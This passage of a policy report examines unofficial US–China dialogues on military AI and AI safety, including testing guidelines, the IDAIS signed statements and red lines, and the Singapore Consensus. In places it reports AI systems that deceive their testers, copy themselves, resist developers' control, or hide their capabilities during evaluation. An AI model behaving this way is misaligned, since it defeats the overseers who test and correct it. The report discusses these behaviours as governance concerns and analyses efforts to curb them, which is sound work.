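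Other details also fit. The former official said that AI had come up as a topic for the series around 2018, and INHR's *Influence of AI technology and governance developments on the LAWS GGE* (2025), a flyer for a UN side event, dates INHR's dialogue to 2018. CNAS's *Jack Shanahan* (2026), a notice for a podcast in which the general discusses the talks, identifies him as an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS. The match is still an inference. The INHR document mentions only the biotechnology group in Thailand, whereas DefenseScoop's sources expected to spend the meeting finishing standards for testing military AI, although one gathering may have done both.

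The organizers call the dialogue "trilateral", meaning that it includes Americans, Chinese and an international group. Its experts have come from 13 countries, including India, France and Russia. The wider group makes the meeting look less like a private US–China negotiation. An Indian or Danish expert can also question both sides without seeming to speak for either. But an American meeting with Russians and Chinese has to assume that two rival governments may hear about the conversation.

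Private donors pay for at least part of the INHR/CNAS dialogue. Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give money away, has funded it, and the charity's *2025 Impact Report* records a further $200,000 for INHR's talks on advanced AI and on AI and biosecurity. In June 2023 the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, gave CNAS an 18-month grant to continue a dialogue on military AI with American, European, Russian and Chinese experts. This may be the same series, since the dates and most of the nationalities match.

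### Telling the Pentagon before and after

Before the Thailand meeting, the American team discussed its plans with Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging-technology offices, and it expected to meet them again to review the results. The former official said that people like Shanahan could also "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues, and that the Americans hoped the Chinese participants did the same at home.

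Talking to officials beforehand gave them a chance to object to a subject or warn the team that a question came close to something classified. Retired officers need such warnings more than most participants, because their duty to protect secrets outlasts their jobs. Afterwards, the team could tell officials what it had heard while people still remembered the exact words. An idea from a private meeting has little effect if nobody in government learns about it. Funders have started to pay for briefing officials too. Founders Pledge gave $50,000 for Brookings and the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, to hold roundtables and briefings for administration officials about the two institutions' own US–China talks on AI.

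The briefings protected the Americans much less than the written record of approved topics protected the weapons laboratories. A chat over a beer leaves no record that participants could show a congressional committee, and even a meeting at the Pentagon proves only that somebody there knew about the trip. Officials probably agree to informal briefings because they can listen without becoming responsible for the dialogue.

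Briefings also create risks for the Chinese side. Chinese participants who know that the Americans will report to the Pentagon have to assume that the American military will hear anything they say. China also defines espionage broadly. If a Pentagon official suggested a question and an American then asked it in Thailand, a Chinese investigator could see the American as gathering intelligence and anyone who answered as a source. Nothing in the DefenseScoop interviews suggests that this happened. Organizers could still reduce the danger by telling everyone at the start that participants will brief their governments, and by refusing to let participants ask questions on behalf of officials.

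The Americans could describe their own briefings in detail, but the former official's "hope" that the Chinese reported back shows that they could only guess who in Beijing heard about the talks.

### An accident between Green-Land and Blue-Land

The former official said that the Chinese participants at first preferred to talk about broad principles. The Americans used invented cases to try to show that principles would not help much in an emergency. In one exercise, involving countries called something like Green-Land and Blue-Land, one country's weapon hits a plane and kills a pilot from the other. An algorithm's mistake caused the strike, and the players had to try to prove that it was unintentional.

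Suppose the weapon was Green-Land's drone and the dead pilot came from Blue-Land. Green-Land immediately says it was an accident. Blue-Land has no reason to believe this, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. Green-Land can offer the drone's records or an investigation, but Blue-Land will suspect that the records were edited, and the investigation would be run by the suspect. The participants quickly recognized that in a tense relationship nobody would accept the explanation. Green-Land would need to have prepared its evidence before the accident by testing the drone properly and telling others how it tests.

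Participants can reach that conclusion without describing a real weapon. A retired Chinese officer can explain why Blue-Land would reject the records without admitting that the Chinese military keeps such records or distrusts American ones. An American can ask what would persuade Blue-Land, which is far less dangerous than asking what would persuade the Central Military Commission. The player's answer also commits nobody, and if a superior later complains, the player can reply that they were representing an imaginary country.

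Invented countries also let people depart from official positions without openly contradicting them. A draft code of conduct for military AI from the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, another mediation body, came out of two years of consultation among Chinese, American and international experts. The organizers wanted to "break away from public positions" and see whether a discreet process could find common ground. The consultation may have been an early stage of the same series, since Shanahan recalls work on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct around 2020. The Brookings–Tsinghua glossary took nearly the opposite approach, with its teams protecting themselves by quoting their governments' published positions.

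The disguise is thin, since everyone knows which two countries the exercise is about. The exercise also can't supply facts that the participants have to withhold. For example, it can show that a government would need good test records to prove that an incident was an accident, but not whether either government has them.

Military AI accidents are a sensible subject for unofficial meetings. *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the American military has decades of experience in preventing accidents with ordinary software but much less with machine learning, which fails in new ways. Its full title adds that China's military "does not want to talk". An exercise with retired officers was possible, though it is a poor substitute for talks with serving ones.

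### From the exercise to testing guidelines

The former official called the exercise "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", who realized they would have to discuss details. This is an American's opinion of what Chinese colleagues learned, and those colleagues might say they had always been willing to discuss details with people they trusted. But the group's later work fits the official's account. The group moved from definitions to testing, and in December 2024 its experts completed a paper listing 22 practices. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) says this took nearly two years of discussion and revision.

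The full list, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation), deals with many of the questions that Blue-Land would ask about its dead pilot:

| Blue-Land's question | What the practices recommend |
| --- | --- |
| Did you test the weapon in realistic conditions? | Use data from conditions as close as possible to real operations, with synthetic data to fill gaps |
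| Had it changed since the tests? | Test again before using it in a new environment, and take special care with systems that keep learning in use |
| Could anyone have stopped it? | Test whether human operators can supervise the system under operational conditions |
| Who will investigate? | Consider standards for investigating serious incidents, including whether the inquiry should go beyond the country responsible |
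| What will you show us? | Consider how much to disclose, taking into account the need to protect classified information |

The first three answers are specific enough that an engineer could check a test plan against them. The last two matter most between rivals, and the experts left them to governments. The former official had hoped for more in this area. The official told DefenseScoop that neither country was likely to let the other's government lead an investigation into its military, so the group wanted standards that would let each trust that the other had found the cause of an incident and kept the weapon out of use until the problem was fixed. The final text says that governments "should consider" writing such standards. Five of the seven practices in the part on standards and incidents are steps for governments to consider.

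Still, a Chinese participant could take this paper home fairly safely, because it reveals nothing about any weapon and repeatedly allows for protecting classified material. It is also more useful than a promise to use AI responsibly, because it gives militaries specific things to test.

Discussing tests brings American participants closer to a legal limit than comparing definitions did. The State Department's rules on helping foreigners with weapons cover testing as well as design, and American policy is to refuse approval for such help to China. A general recommendation to test in realistic conditions is far from that limit, but an American who explained to a Chinese engineer why a particular drone kept failing its trials would be much closer to it. Using invented countries helps here too, as long as the drone is also invented.

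The dialogue's later paper on AI and biotechnology protects individuals in another way, by listing participants' countries but not their names. It also says that the text does not necessarily reflect everyone's views. A Chinese biologist could therefore influence the text without having to sign it. Fifteen organizations endorsed the paper, including Tianjin University's biosafety center, two other Chinese bodies and Concordia AI, which works in China and Singapore. CNAS co-hosted the dialogue and its experts helped draft the paper, but CNAS did not endorse it because it never takes institutional positions.

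Some participants have been willing to appear in public. INHR's flyer for a September 2025 event at the UN in Geneva lists Zhang Ling, a retired associate professor from China's National Defense University, alongside American, Russian, Indian and Danish speakers, and identifies them all as past participants in INHR's dialogue. People who choose to disclose their attendance run less risk than people whose names leak.

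### The 75% remark

Participants were not always diplomatic in private. The former official remembered a discussion at one meeting about what error rate would be acceptable in a weapon, in which a Chinese official said something like "we need a 75% safety level". When the Americans asked in disbelief whether a 25% risk of an accident was acceptable, he replied, "Yeah, what's the cost of that? One dead American?"

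The former official thought the man might have been joking but called the exchange "pretty contentious". The remark is decent evidence that participants did not stick to prepared statements, since no ministry would have approved it. It also shows why they needed confidentiality, because if a newspaper had printed the man's name, he could have become briefly notorious in the United States and embarrassed his own government. The story became public without his name, the date or the place.

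The story still became public because an American told it to a reporter, and readers may now remember it better than anything in the testing guidelines. The Chatham House Rule would allow this, but a strict off-the-record agreement would not, and it is unclear from the interviews which applied. Chinese participants who recognized the scene could reasonably conclude that the Americans will repeat memorable stories from the meetings. The former official also referred to "a Chinese official", which is puzzling because the dialogue is supposed to have no officials. The Chinese participant may have been retired, or the former official may have used the word loosely.

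The Americans learned from this frank remark that at least one person was willing to be flippant about their deaths, but they didn't learn what failure rate the Chinese military accepts in its own weapons. The final paper doesn't give a number either. It says that errors by generative AI in weapons and critical decision-making must stay within "negligible limits", which testers should specify clearly. Any ordinary reading of that wording would rule out a one-in-four chance of an accident, but each military can decide which lower rates count as negligible.

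### Intelligence collection

Critics of such meetings say they give Chinese intelligence an easy chance to question well-connected Americans. The former official did not deny this, and told DefenseScoop that somebody at every meeting was surely there to gather information about the American team. The official said this was fine because the Americans wanted to pass information on. If a Chinese intelligence officer writes a report, the message reaches Beijing faster. Shanahan said he completely understood the pessimism and went into every meeting with "eyes wide open".

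This is a better answer than claiming that no spies attend. CNAS openly lists intelligence experience, along with military and diplomatic service, among the backgrounds of the academics and former officials at earlier meetings. If the Americans want Beijing to understand that a badly tested weapon could start a war by accident, an intelligence collector who reports this back helps them. They also have no reason to panic over a suspicious question, since they have decided in advance what they are willing to tell the Chinese government.

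But the answer covers only what the Americans intend to say. A good intelligence collector also notices which members of the delegation the others defer to, which questions make people uncomfortable and where the Americans disagree among themselves. Hecker came to think that Chinese visitors to the weapons laboratories had learned more from how the Americans worked than from any particular secret. This kind of collection is harder to prevent because it doesn't depend on anyone making a mistake.

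If both sides know that the Americans expect their words to reach Beijing, an analyst there has good reason to discount them as something the Americans wanted China to believe. The meeting therefore works best for arguments the analyst can check independently, like the reasoning about the dead pilot. An American's assurance that the Pentagon tests its weapons thoroughly would be much less convincing.

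Americans who assume that someone is collecting intelligence therefore share their opinions freely but are careful about which facts they disclose. They can criticize Pentagon policy, argue about principles and play Blue-Land with enthusiasm, but they can't describe an unpublished accident, even if it would teach the other side something about safety.

The assumption constrains their Chinese colleagues more, since whoever is reporting on the Americans can report on them too. The 75% remark is therefore weaker evidence of candor than it first appears. A joke about a dead American was offensive but probably posed little risk to the man's standing at home. Telling the Americans that a Chinese weapon had failed its tests would have been much riskier, and nobody has reported a Chinese participant doing that.

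## The International Dialogues on AI Safety and their signed statements

Most of the people who met in Geneva and Thailand stayed anonymous. The organizers of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts, also keep the discussions private, but they publish the conclusions with participants' names. Some of the signatories are among the most famous computer scientists, so their statements attract much more attention than an appeal from unnamed experts would.

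Four scientists convened the first meeting in 2023, and all four took part in the fifth in 2026. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The others are Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, which started as a project of the American nonprofit FAR.AI, runs the series.

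### From Ditchley Park to London

The scientists first met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023, less than two weeks before Britain's AI Safety Summit. Nineteen people signed the meeting's statement. Most were academics, and four worked in China. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2023) contains the text. The signatories wanted governments to register models above a certain capability level, including open-source copies, and to require outside audits. They said operators should immediately shut down every copy of a system that crossed a "red line". They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

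They left the red lines themselves for the next meeting, which the Safe AI Forum held with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that an AI system should not do, or in some cases even be able to do:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- act to increase its own power unduly
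- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

The 24 signatories included ByteDance's head of research and the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer of language models. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who helped start the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, also signed. No employee of a leading American AI company signed, so the developers' expertise was mainly on the Chinese side, the opposite of the Geneva talks.

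In Venice that September, the Safe AI Forum partnered with the Berggruen Institute, which also funds the Brookings–Tsinghua talks. The participants worked on how to enforce the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed international agreements on preparing for emergencies, more research on verification, and a "safety assurance framework". The framework would require the developer of a highly capable model to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince scientists that the design is safe. The 31 signatories included Sam Bowman of Anthropic, former Irish president Mary Robinson and Zhipu's chief scientist.

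The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 was about AI systems that deceive people or escape their control. Two Shanghai research institutes were partners, and the 32 signatories included two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under China's industry ministry. Earlier statements had mostly placed these dangers in the future, but the Shanghai signatories warned that some systems were already able and inclined to resist their developers' control. According to IDAIS, they called for mandatory safety testing, verifiable global red lines, and research on systems that are safe by design.

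In April 2026 the group met at the Royal Society in London, in a meeting co-hosted by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and focused on the use of AI by criminals and terrorists. The full statement is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories predicted that within a year, groups with very few resources would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that previously only states could. They recommended testing the most dangerous models and delaying them if necessary, and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordinating the response.

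Signing a statement does not prove that someone attended the meeting in person. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) lists the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton among those who attended in Beijing. But Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, reported in its *Special Edition* that Hinton's visit to China in July 2025 appeared to be his first, so he probably joined the Beijing meeting remotely.

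### How the Venice statement came together

The Venice meeting is the best documented. The scientists began with sessions on early-warning thresholds, AI safety institutes, verification and international institutions, and wrote the statement from those discussions. This work took up the first half of the event, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. Robinson and other policy figures then joined, the scientists presented the statement to them, and the whole group discussed how governments might put it into practice.

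This order let the scientists decide what they believed about the technology before anybody told them what a government would accept. But the people who knew most about governments arrived late. Robinson, for example, might have pointed out that a proposed institution had no obvious host, but only after the scientists had agreed on it. The organizers don't publish drafts, so outsiders can't tell whether the late arrivals changed the statements before signing them.

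Some preparation happens between meetings. In March 2026, a month before London, the Safe AI Forum's chief executive, Fynn Heide, took a delegation to Tsinghua to discuss safety with Yao and others, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Organizers also sign the statements. Four of the 31 people who signed in Venice worked for the Safe AI Forum, and a fifth ran FAR.AI, so slightly fewer outsiders agreed than the number of signatures suggests.

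In Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists met senior Chinese officials and company executives after their discussions. IDAIS reports that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines. It is unclear whether any of them had seen a draft of the statement beforehand. That would matter a good deal to a Chinese scientist, because an official who objects to a draft can have it changed, but after publication can only blame the people who signed it.

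These meetings were the closest the series came to private diplomacy for the Americans. Asking Chinese officials to support limits on self-copying AI is very unlikely to violate the Logan Act, and it helps that critics can read exactly what the scientists requested. A hostile politician could still use a photograph of the meetings against the participants.

### Why signing is safer than sharing a test result

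If the researcher from the Beijing workshop signs the red line against AI systems that mislead their designers, a state security officer who reads it will find nothing about any laboratory's models. The researcher will have revealed only an opinion that many other people share.

If the researcher instead gave an American colleague a file of 500 test runs, marked to show where the company's model deceived its testers, they would take all the legal risks of answering the workshop question aloud and disclose far more detail. No lawyer could promise that sharing the file was safe, although a cautious person could sign the statement without asking one.

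The principles also match what China's leaders say in public. Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference in July 2025 that humanity should always control AI, according to Concordia AI. A year later President Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control", as quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American institute that wants the two countries to cooperate. A Chinese scientist who signs an appeal for human control therefore does not risk going further than the leadership has. Signing an appeal against AI censorship or surveillance would be riskier, but the statements' main recommendations include neither.

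The same recommendation can be riskier for one side's signatories than for the other's. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 required companies to register many public generative-AI services with the authorities. Two months later, the Ditchley Park signatories called for compulsory registration of powerful models, which would have extended existing policy in China but was new and contentious in the United States.

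Signing a statement is riskier than speaking anonymously because the signatories' names stay online after the politics change. A future congressional investigator looking for Americans who had worked with Chinese state institutions on AI policy could start with the signature pages. A Chinese scientist's signature could also be used against them if Beijing decided that foreigners were using safety as an excuse to hold China back.

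Test results can still reach these discussions if someone publishes them first. In December 2024, Chinese researchers reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) that AI systems had copied themselves without human help. Pan Xudong of Fudan University, one of the researchers, signed the Shanghai statement seven months later. The London signatories also relied on public evidence, so neither group needed anyone to disclose an unpublished test. The London statement said that AI could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, which closely matches what Anthropic had announced about Claude Mythos earlier that month.

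The statements only partly substitute for sharing data. A laboratory can learn from the Beijing text that it should test whether its models mislead their designers, but not whether another company's model started doing so after a particular kind of training, or what the first signs were.

### Did the texts become more specific?

A useful commitment would tell a company or government when it has to act, what it has to do and who will check. The five statements compare as follows:

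| Meeting | When a duty applies | Who should do what | How others would check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ditchley Park, 2023 | Above "a certain capability threshold" | Governments register models; developers give authorities their risk assessments | Independent audits; monitoring of large data centers |
| Beijing, 2024 | Above compute or capability thresholds; at five red lines | Governments register models and training runs; developers show that their systems won't cross the lines | An international audit of national rules, with access to global markets at stake |
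| Venice, 2024 | At early-warning levels set below the red lines | Developers submit safety cases; governments could require experts to approve them | Auditors with access to staff, systems and records; new ways to check other countries' claims |
| Shanghai, 2025 | For advanced models; at global red lines | Developers test models and monitor them before and after release | An international body that coordinates standards and verification |
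| London, 2026 | At cyber thresholds that governments and developers set together | Developers test models, delay risky releases and verify users' identities | Each leading AI country evaluates models itself |

The dialogues made the least progress on thresholds. The Ditchley Park, Beijing, Venice and London texts all depend on them, but none contains a value that a regulator could apply. Scientists could have proposed one. President Biden's executive order, issued the same month as the Ditchley Park meeting, required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Scientists have good reason to be wary of signing such a figure, because it is crude and soon goes out of date, but companies can at least use it to determine whether the rule applies to them.

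The statements' one clear spending target became vaguer. The Ditchley Park and Beijing signatories asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Venice, they asked for international research funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research. The London text has no spending figure. One speaker at a forum that Concordia AI held in Shanghai in 2024 suggested 10%, so experts who wanted companies to spend more did not necessarily agree on how much.

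The recommended duties became more specific between the Ditchley Park and London statements. Suppose a company has trained a model that can find security flaws in hospital software and plans to let anyone download it. Under the Ditchley Park recommendations, the company would register the model, submit to an audit and satisfy regulators that it wouldn't cross red lines that nobody had yet defined. Under the London recommendations, the company would first test the model's ability to carry out attacks. If the result were above a threshold, it would delay the release, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Meanwhile, it would give verified defenders access so that hospitals could fix their software. A security team could start planning from the London recommendations, but someone would still have to set the threshold.

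The signatories' proposals for checking on governments became less ambitious between Venice and London. In Venice they wanted methods that would let one country verify another's claims about AI safety, possibly including hardware built into AI chips. In London they asked each leading country to build its own capacity to evaluate models, and recommended that countries share information about threats. They proposed no way for China and the United States to check each other's tests. The change of subject may explain this. A terrorist with a capable model threatens both countries, so they can cooperate without proving anything to each other, whereas a promise not to build dangerous systems gives little assurance unless the other side can check it.

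The change of subject also let the group avoid addressing whether any company had crossed its earlier red line on cyberattacks. In Beijing, the signatories had wanted no AI system to be *able* to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. Two years later, they wrote that AI could already perform attacks that used to take specialists weeks, and they recommended controlling who could use the most capable models. The London text does not mention the red line. Under the Ditchley Park standard, a system that had crossed it should have been shut down, along with every copy.

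The later statements are more concrete mainly where the group chose a narrower problem. The Beijing and Venice statements are still the most specific on the original question of which systems nobody should build and what should happen if somebody does.

### What the signatures hide

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who signed the Beijing statement, said afterwards that there had been "remarkable agreement" on safety and red lines, according to Silicon UK. He may well be right, but the organizers publish the names of signatories and not a full list of attendees, so the published record would not show anyone who disagreed enough to refuse to sign.

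People who disagree can also sign the same statement. The first Beijing red line would forbid an AI system from improving itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". Suppose an engineer approves a project on Monday, and AI agents spend the week designing and training a better model without further help. One signatory could say that the engineer's approval was enough, and another that the system had crossed the line because nobody assisted it. Companies that automate much of their research already face this question. The term "legal compact" in the London text is also ambiguous, since it could mean a treaty, a domestic law or an agreement between a government and its companies.

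The Chinese and English versions also differ in places. The English version of the Ditchley Park statement says AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, while the Chinese version says it will. The English version asks developers to satisfy regulators that their systems won't cross the red lines, and the Chinese version adds that they must do so to obtain the regulators' approval. The London statement ends by saying that "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, which the official Chinese translation gives as hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. These differences look like loose translation and probably do little harm.

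A difference between the English and Chinese versions of a footnote in the London statement could matter more. The English defines "non-state actors" as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities, while the Chinese defines them as actors without government authorization. A private company that hacks foreign networks for a security service fits only the English definition, and American prosecutors have charged employees of Chinese contractors with this kind of hacking. Two governments could agree to act against non-state attackers and then find that they disagreed about some of the most important cases. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams compared their definitions side by side partly to catch such problems.

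Organizers can publish a joint document without claiming that everyone agrees. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report on a meeting in Athens about red lines, states that its proposals "do not represent full consensus" but gathered notable support in group discussions. This gives readers a more accurate picture of the discussions and lets a participant deny having backed any particular proposal. However, the report carries less political weight than a signed statement, because officials cannot cite it as something that Hinton and Yao both signed.

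### The objection that principles are cheap

It is fair to question what a statement achieves if a Chinese scientist can sign it safely because it reveals nothing and commits the government to nothing. Many other AI safety initiatives also rely on voluntary commitments or broadly defined principles, according to the review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025).

The Venice signatories referred readers to the red lines from Beijing, so Futurism was a little unfair to complain that their statement was detailed about remedies but vague about risks. A more serious weakness is that signatories usually can't carry out what they recommend. Zhipu's chief executive and ByteDance's head of research endorsed spending a third of AI research budgets on safety, but neither company is publicly known to have done it.

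Zhang has made the strongest claim about the series' influence. In FAR.AI's account of the Venice meeting, he said many governments, "including China", had used the statements as a critical and credible reference in writing policies and regulations. He knows Chinese policymaking far better than most outsiders, but he helped found the series and gave no example.

His claim is most plausible if it means that officials heard the arguments. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) records that Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and a member of the Communist Party's 24-member Politburo, met Hinton on July 24, 2025, during the Shanghai dialogue. Concordia AI points out that the official accounts of Hinton's meetings do not reveal which risks anyone discussed. Officials elsewhere have at least noticed the statements. *The Annual AI Governance Report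 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, cites both the Ditchley Park and Beijing statements.

The signatories in Venice urged governments to fund AI safety institutes properly, and in February 2025 Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. An official from China's economic planning agency later confirmed that the government had supported its creation. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call its emergence a pivotal moment for Chinese governance of the most advanced AI. Yao spoke at CnAISDA's safety session at the 2025 World AI Conference, as did Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements.

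This shows that people who sign IDAIS statements have influence in China, but not that the statements gave them that influence or that officials needed the Venice text to see why China should have such a body. Britain and the United States had announced their own institutes in 2023, and China lacked an obvious counterpart to send to international meetings. It's also unclear whether the statements influenced the leaders' speeches about keeping AI under control, because MIRI traces China's willingness to engage on global AI governance to at least 2017, six years before the scientists met at Ditchley Park.

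The wording of a Chinese laboratory's safety policy is better evidence. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks. It sets red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers including self-replication, deception, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and uncontrolled AI research. Most of these dangers appear in the Beijing statement, and the Venice statement, which two of the laboratory's researchers signed, had proposed early-warning thresholds. The two organizations then tested 18 models against the indicators and published the results, which is much more than signing a statement commits anyone to do.

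Even here, the statements were only one possible source. American companies had already written similar thresholds into their own safety policies, and the laboratory's director had proposed warning lines and red lines two months before Venice. The laboratory is also not a regulator, and Chinese companies' broader promises are much less specific. By July 2025, CAICT had collected commitments from 22 companies and 43 summaries of how they carried them out, but Concordia AI found the summaries generic, with little detail about individual companies' practices.

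Zhang is probably right that Chinese officials read the statements and may have found them useful. Showing that the statements influenced policy would take a regulation that cited one or an official who described using one. So far, the visible effect is mostly on people who already took the risks seriously. They can tell a skeptical manager or ministry that Hinton, Yao and Fu Ying support the same measure, which helps in a system where it is risky to be the only person asking for caution.

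### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025, Singapore's government tried a less political kind of agreement by inviting scientists to agree on which safety problems researchers should work on, without deciding what governments should forbid. The Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the aim as finding areas of technical research that experts broadly consider valuable. The result reflects the views of more than 100 experts from 11 countries, according to the organizers' article *Strengthening global AI Safety*.

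The Singapore Consensus sorted AI safety research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. The second edition, in July 2026, added a fourth, on how society can withstand failures and misuse that developers don't prevent. All four IDAIS founders sat on its steering committee. Its contributors included employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, as well as Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, which is more rival companies than appear on any IDAIS list.

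Employers would mind less if their staff endorsed research priorities than if they called for restrictions on products. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes itself as "not a policy document", and its contributors took part as individuals. An engineer can say that the field needs better tests without asking an employer to delay a product or a government to ban one. The Consensus also argues that countries and companies can agree on priorities, and share much of what they learn apart from sensitive intellectual property, with little or no loss of competitive advantage. This is more convincing for the list of priorities than for the research itself, because some safety methods also make models more useful.

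The 2026 contributors concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that companies need stronger incentives to use them. More research won't solve that problem, and a research agenda can't be used to tell anyone to stop. The IDAIS signatories are at least willing to say what companies should have to do.

The Singapore document comes closer to answering the question from the Beijing workshop. Its contributors write that behavior which undermines human control is now a major practical obstacle to safety testing, and they ask for tests that still work when a model realizes it is being tested and hides what it can do. Some contributors may have learned about this from their own companies' unreleased models and others from published papers, but with more than 100 names on the list, a reader can't tell who learned it where. The researcher from the workshop could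 therefore have helped write that passage without admitting anything. A laboratory in the other country would still learn that it should look for the problem, but it would have to work out for itself what kind of training causes the behavior.

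## China's travel controls on AI researchers and the choice of venue

Participants usually have to travel to draft joint statements or work through hypothetical accidents together. Organizers of US–China dialogues have often held them outside both countries, in places including Geneva, Dubai and Thailand. Since 2025, Chinese authorities have reportedly made such trips harder for the people who build the country's most advanced AI systems, and rules published in 2026 let the authorities punish travelers after they return. American experts have meanwhile grown warier of visiting China.

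### Why organizers meet in third countries

Organizers rarely explain in public why they chose a city, so outsiders have to infer the reasons. Control of the venue is probably important. If a dialogue meets at a Beijing institute, the Chinese side chooses the building and the staff, and American visitors have to assume that a security service can listen. Chinese visitors to Washington have to assume much the same. The delegations could still be overheard at a hotel in Geneva or Singapore, but neither is the other's guest, and nobody has to explain at home why they went to the rival's capital.

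Visas are often easier too. Since February 2024, Chinese citizens have been able to visit Singapore for up to 30 days without a visa, as Americans already could. Switzerland is less convenient because Chinese visitors normally need a visa, and entering the United States can be harder still. In the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), agreed in Beijing, American and Chinese experts ask Washington to consider easing conference visas for Chinese scholars who work on semiconductors and AI.

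The main legal benefit of meeting in a third country is that both sides avoid each other's border officers and exit bans. But the host country can still act for one side, as Canada did in 2018 when it arrested Meng Wanzhou, an executive of the Chinese technology company Huawei, at the request of the United States. The Taipei Times (2025), relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, described Chinese officials' fear that traveling AI executives could become bargaining chips and drew a parallel with Meng's case. Switzerland and Singapore also have extradition treaties with the United States. This poses little risk to a professor with no legal trouble, but an executive whose company is under American investigation should consult a lawyer before flying to either country.

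Host governments can also come under pressure over the guest list. RightsCon, a digital rights conference, expected almost 2,600 participants in Lusaka, Zambia, in May 2026. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Weekly Brief* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities pressed Zambia to exclude Taiwanese participants, reportedly because the venue had been built with Chinese government money. The organizer, Access Now, refused to bar them and canceled the event days before it was due to start. A closed meeting of 30 people is a much less obvious target, and Switzerland is harder to pressure than Zambia, but an organizer who wants to invite a Taiwanese chip expert should find out early how the host government would react.

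### Home laws still apply

If the American from the Beijing workshop asked about the deceptive model in Singapore instead, the Chinese researcher's answer could break the same secrecy and espionage laws, and the researcher would still be returning to China afterward. The American would be no freer to explain controlled technology in Singapore than in Beijing.

An organizer's home law still applies at events held abroad. Scheduling NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, for Sydney did not prevent a dispute over US sanctions. In March 2026, the American foundation that runs the conference published a handbook that tied paper submissions to compliance with those sanctions. Two days later, according to Caixin Global (2026), the China Computer Federation called on Chinese researchers not to submit papers or provide academic services to the conference. NeurIPS clarified the policy and apologized,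 but CAST, an influential Chinese science association, still refused to count papers accepted there when assessing scientists' work, The Wire China (2026) reported.

Participants in dialogues that produce joint texts could run into a version of the same problem. According to Caixin Global, the US Treasury said in 2004 that ordinary peer review and copyediting were allowed, but that co-authoring work with a sanctioned party might not be. Many American restrictions on Chinese companies cover only investment or exports, so they wouldn't forbid an American to write a statement with those companies' employees. Organizers still need to know which restrictions apply before drafting starts.

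Officials can also pressure an organizer who visits their country on other business. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Weekly Brief* reports a May 2026 conversation between Peter Tan, who chaired the board of a group called the USCCA, and a professor named Yang. Tan said two Chinese officials had approached him during a trip to Shanghai and demanded that Yang's name be removed from a conference agenda. This is Tan's account, and the conference was not a US–China AI dialogue, but people who organize such dialogues probably visit China often.

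### What unnamed sources have reported

Most of what outsiders know about China's controls on AI researchers comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. In early 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. The Decoder's *China's AI experts get quiet warning to skip US travel* reports that there was no formal ban, but that officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province told executives to visit the United States or its allies only on urgent business. The authorities were worried that talented people might leak technical information, be detained or not come back.

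Taken literally, that advice would rule out many of the places where dialogues meet, including Britain, Italy, Germany and Thailand, which are American allies, but not Switzerland or Singapore. Chinese professors still went to Munich in February 2026 and took part in the London dialogue in April, so either the advice did not cover academics or officials made exceptions.

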